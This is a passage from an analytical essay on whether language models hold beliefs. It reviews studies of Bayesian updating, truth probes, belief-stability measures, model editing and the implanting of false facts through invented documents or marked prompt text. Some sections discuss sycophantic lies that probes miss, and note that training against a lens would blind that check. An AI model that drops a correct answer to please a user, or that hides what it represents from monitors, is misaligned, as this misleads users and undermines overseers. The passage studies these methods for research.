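Models can also get worse at updating their beliefs as evidence accumulates. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the models' updates about their opponent became too small and matched Bayes' theorem less closely as the rounds went on. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got worse, but more slowly. The measure may exaggerate the problem because it uses log odds, in which going from 99% to 99.9% is a slightly bigger step than going from 50% to 90%. A model that is already nearly sure can fail to become even surer without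 making a worse decision.

Filbry and colleagues reported much better results in October 2026. They invented worlds of fictional proteins, with made-up classes and experiments, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

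In the protein worlds, the researchers supplied the starting probabilities, so the models had to apply the theorem to someone else's numbers. A student can do that perfectly in an exam and still dismiss evidence against her own opinions. Similarly, a chatbot that reasons can probably work out the 72% if the driver gives it the other three figures, but it might not lower its own confidence in the 1931 date by the right amount when she mentions the register.

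### What predictability leaves out

A bank's credit-scoring program may be easier to predict than any chatbot, because it reduces each applicant to one number that determines its decisions about loans, limits and interest rates. But if an applicant shows that the program used the wrong income, someone at the bank has to defend or withdraw the score, because the program can't.

Smolin and Wilder's prompts likewise never challenged a model's belief or asked it to give up a claim. Their results are the kind of evidence an interpretationist looks for, since on that view having a belief is largely a matter of being predictable in this way. Brandom also requires a speaker to answer for what she says, so on his account the results cover only part of what matters. For example, a chatbot might recommend the detour whenever its credence in a weight limit is above 10%, and still keep that credence at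 80% after the driver has refuted its only reason for believing there is a limit.

Yes-or-no questions also test only a small part of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge this and want future work to go beyond single decisions. With one number per case, a researcher can check whether a model treats a patient as high risk throughout, but not whether its belief about Mill Bridge's age fits its belief about the weight limit, or whether it would notice that both beliefs rest on the same rule. Some positions can't naturally be expressed as a number. Claude's view that governments should regulate AI companions without banning them balanced several claims, and a researcher couldn't learn which one Claude would give up first from the probability that the view is correct.

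## Looking for stable beliefs inside the model

The tests so far judge a model by what it writes, but two models can write the same thing for different reasons. If the driver insists that Mill Bridge dates from 1950 and the chatbot agrees, it may now represent 1950 as the true date, or it may still represent 1931 as true and write 1950 only to match her claim. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with probes, the small classifiers that Cox and colleagues used to predict a model's answer before it started reasoning.

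### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers give a model many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". For each statement, they record the model's activity at one layer as a list of numbers, *x*. The probe never sees the statement itself. A common type of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

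P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate true statements from false ones. Researchers then test the probe on new statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used 80% of its statements for training and 20% for testing, and found that probes were most accurate in the middle layers.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a system trained to predict text would separate truth from falsehood at all. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a tiny model on such text, and it first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this, because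 the explanation has the model tracking truth only as a means to prediction.

### What a successful probe leaves open

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects the model ought to know about, coherent across related statements, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it when generating text.

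Accuracy alone is a weak test of a probe because the probe can learn something that merely accompanies truth, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online. An early probe was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts that contained no negations. After the researchers added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when its training data included some negated sentences.

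Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that putting a supporting or contradicting sentence before a statement generally changed the probe's reading, as it should, but that irrelevant sentences often changed it too. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that when a probe did better than the model's own answers, in many cases it was because the probe was better calibrated when the answer was uncertain, so a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily mean the model is lying.

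Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether Llama 3.3 70B represents different kinds of truth in the same way. They trained probes on five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. But these probes did little better than guessing at detecting what the researchers call sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer after a user who claimed relevant expertise gave a different one.

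That failure would matter to the driver because it affects the very case where she would want a probe. But an expert's opinion is some evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its belief instead of lying. In those cases, a probe that classified the new answer as true would have been right.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did work on all of them, so the model's activity contains a general signal for truth. To test whether a model uses this signal, Ying and colleagues pushed the activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, along various directions while it processed factual questions. Most directions specific to one subject made the right answer more likely relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average. The general direction, though best for reading truth across subjects, made it about 7% less likely. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture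 of the specific ones, with no role of its own. Even the specific directions had small effects, and they mostly strengthened answers the model already favored.

To test whether the driver's chatbot uses the internal representation that a probe has found for "Mill Bridge has a weight limit", researchers could shift that representation toward false and then ask for a route. If the chatbot still sent her truck around the bridge, either it doesn't use what the probe found or it had another reason for the detour.

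### Measuring how stable a belief is

A probe reads one statement at a time, so it can give two beliefs the same score even if one would give way much more easily. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to measure this difference. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a belief should remain probable enough to count as a belief when one supposes anything else that one doesn't reject. Leitgeb's test is all or nothing, whereas theirs counts how often a belief passes:

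γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* in *X* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) ÷ (number of statements in *X*)

Here *P* is the belief, *t* is the threshold for belief, and *X* contains every other statement in the test that the model believes or is undecided about.

Suppose *P* is "Mill Bridge dates from 1931", the chatbot's support for it is 80%, and the threshold is 55%. With five other statements, the calculation could go like this:

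| Supposing that… | Support for 1931 | Above 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Bridge is open | 79% | Yes |
| Mill Bridge is a county bridge | 78% | Yes |
| Weir Bridge dates from 1928 | 77% | Yes |
| The county replaced several bridges in the 1960s | 58% | Yes |
| A flood badly damaged Mill Bridge in 1960 | 49% | No |

The belief passes four times out of five, so γ = 0.8. Another belief with 80% support might pass all five times, or only twice. If the chatbot rejects "Mill Bridge dates from 1962", that statement is not in *X*, so the score doesn't measure how the chatbot would respond to the register.

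To estimate these numbers, Dies and colleagues trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" examples were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They counted a statement as a belief if the probe's most likely label for it was "true", and they set *t* to the lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs. For the conditional probabilities, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and trained a second probe on the model's activity.

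They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The newest dates from March 2025. The values in the table are medians across the models, except those in the fourth row.

| | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variation in stability predicted by the belief's own probability | 46% | 39% | 47% |
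| Adjustment needed for coherence, in percentage points | 1.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Models whose less stable beliefs moved more when challenged | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Extra movement of less stable beliefs, in percentage points | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The second row shows that a belief's probability does not fully determine its stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable for their probability across models, though Dies and colleagues caution that this could come from testing every model with the same statements and probing method. Beliefs were not consistently more stable in larger models.

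The third row concerns the coherence of the readings for *P*, for *x* and for "Given *x*, *P*". The three readings are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent, but small adjustments to the readings were usually enough to make the rest coherent. The stability scores could still be off by more than a few points, because a small adjustment can move many readings across the threshold.

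For the last two rows, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. The model judged each statement true or false, then faced three objections without evidence, such as "Are you sure about that?" They measured movement by the average change in the probability of the original answer from one round to the next:

*M*(*P*) = (|*u*₁ − *u*₀| + |*u*₂ − *u*₁| + |*u*₃ − *u*₂|) / 3

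where *u*₀ is the probability before any objection and *u*₁ to *u*₃ are the probabilities after each one. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, or 83.3%. But the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of them. It was entirely below zero in one and included zero in the other 24. The measure also ignores direction, so a model that became more confident in its answer counts as having moved. Stability therefore seems to be related to behavior under pressure, but the relation is weak, and it doesn't tell us which beliefs a model would actually give up.

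Dies and colleagues don't want developers to use stability as a target, because a false belief that survived all counterevidence would get a perfect score. They also warn that the absolute scores depend on the probe and the method of estimating conditional probabilities, and that a probe's reading may not be the model's own credence. The statements were all simple and came from three controlled datasets, so they may not resemble those in real conversations.

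They also mention that every *x* counts equally. This limit seems to me more serious than they suggest, because most pairs of statements in these datasets appear to be unrelated. Where one drug is used has no bearing on another drug, so supposing one statement should not change belief in the other. A low score may then show that irrelevant sentences easily affect the model or the probe, as Schouten and colleagues found, and not that the belief conflicts with anything else the model accepts.

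The conditional probabilities are also unusual because the researchers labeled "Given *x*, *P*" as true in their training examples when *P* was true and *x* was not false. Coherent readings could therefore never show more support for *P* given *x* than for *P* alone, even if *x* were excellent evidence for *P*. Dies and colleagues tried a second method without this restriction. It ranked beliefs in a broadly similar way, but most of its scores were close to 1.

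Stability also doesn't show how much else depends on a belief, which Sokol and colleagues call its centrality. The chatbot's belief that Mill Bridge dates from 1931 could be very stable even if nothing depended on it. Measuring centrality requires changing the belief and seeing what else changes as a result.

### Editing a fact and checking what follows

In model editing, researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. For example, they might make it complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London". They then check whether related answers change and unrelated ones stay the same.

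This assumes that we know which answers should change. Hase and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that we often don't, because editing a model is a form of belief revision and has the same difficulties. Suppose we edit a model to accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability the model should assign to each option.

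The right change also depends on background beliefs. Suppose someone has seen every object in the world but one, and every raven she saw was black. If the last object turns out to be a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If millions of objects were still unseen, a green apple would give her almost no evidence about ravens. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs.

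The editing method also receives only a sentence and its new ending, with no source for the claim, yet the model must accept the edit to pass the test. This is open to the same objection as AGM's Success postulate, that some new information deserves to be doubted. Hase and colleagues also question whether a model has a single set of beliefs to edit.

They avoided some of these problems by training a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from the database Wikidata and fitting a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit to the language model, they used the Bayesian model to calculate the exact probability that every related statement should have. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so the edit had changed the model's answer about the new fact without properly changing the answers that depended on it. This shows a weakness of the editing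 method, but it is weaker evidence of how a chatbot would respond if someone told it the same fact in conversation and gave a reason to believe it.

### Implanting a fact with invented documents

Slocum and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment with cake-baking temperatures, describe a whole world in which the false fact is true, including background and consequences. This makes it clearer what should follow from the fact. They gave the model instructions, trained it on invented documents, or edited its weights directly, using each method to implant 24 such facts.

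The tests of generality used questions about distant consequences of a fact, without mentioning the fact itself. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Instructions and documents both influenced such estimates. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of the fact but not others.

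In a test of resistance to scrutiny, each model was told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The model with instructions often went back to the truth, while the one trained on documents mostly didn't. In a separate experiment with six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. The model rarely reversed a position it had settled on early in its reasoning.

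Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Under an interpretationist account, it is hard to say which law this model believed, because neither belief predicts its behavior in both situations.

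Slocum and colleagues then applied a standard truth probe to the models' internal activity. It mostly classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false, again except for the most implausible facts. But it did the same for the model with instructions, which, as we saw, often gave up the claim in an argument. The probe missed a difference that an ordinary conversation revealed.

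In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and used 20 ordinary facts for comparison. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

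The probe could distinguish those facts, but that doesn't prove the model disbelieved them. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts to reduce this problem, but documents about true facts may still read differently from documents about false ones, because true facts need less defending.

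### A model that accepts whatever fact it is given

Training on documents has to be repeated for each new set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between special markers in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document. Then they tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

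One of these facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that only repeats the claim may still fail when someone asks how far above sea level Canada's capital is. To pass, the model had to use the fact without mentioning that it came from its instructions. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

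On questions about consequences and rough estimates, this model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except for events after its original training data ended. It gave up the facts more readily than those models when a user objected twice, first by asking whether it was sure and then by claiming that authoritative references disagreed. Giving way is the right response if the references are real, but the difference still shows that this model held the facts less firmly.

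To look for hidden doubt, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity makes the model more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This is evidence against the idea that the trained model was silently rejecting the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model believed the claim, since a model that only acts as if a claim is true may not activate those words either.

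They also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source, which raised its scores further. They point out that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the markers. The lens was a useful check because the reward depended only on the model's text. If developers trained a model to lower its count of words like "false", the lens would also lose much of its value as a check.

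Slocum and colleagues' method implants beliefs in the model's weights, so the false baking temperature appears in every new conversation. Sutradhar and Roger instead chose their training settings so that the model would accept a fact only while it was between the markers. If this is belief, it belongs to the instance and disappears when the text is removed, much like the chatbot's acceptance of the register. The largest models Sutradhar and Roger tried had 27 billion weights, and they expect that stronger models might be better at detecting conflicts between a supplied fact and their existing knowledge.

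### What internal evidence adds

Internal evidence is most useful when training may have led a model to write something other than what it represents as true, for example by rewarding it for pleasing users or for hiding where a claim came from. Asking the model more questions may not help, because the same training shapes every reply. Researchers can also change the model's internal activity to test whether a representation causes an answer, which they can't establish by reading the answer.

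Researchers still have to check a reading of a model's internals against evidence from outside the reading itself. Truth probes learn from statements whose truth people already know, and researchers judge whether a model uses a representation by how its answers change. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* accepts that many theories of belief don't require any particular internal representation, and recommends looking inside partly because models' behavior offered so little evidence in 2024. Models now carry out practical tasks with tools, as they did in Slocum and colleagues' work, so there is more behavior to study.

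None of this would satisfy Brandom or Fenoglio, for whom commitment is a standing that a speaker has among people who can challenge it. Suppose a probe showed that the chatbot had represented Mill Bridge as dating from 1962 while telling the driver 1931. She would learn that its answer was insincere, or at least didn't match what the model represented. But 1931 would still be the claim that somebody has to defend or withdraw, just as a man who promises to repay a loan owes the money even if he never meant to pay. If the chatbot had never given her a date, even a perfectly stable representation of 1931 wouldn't create the commitment.
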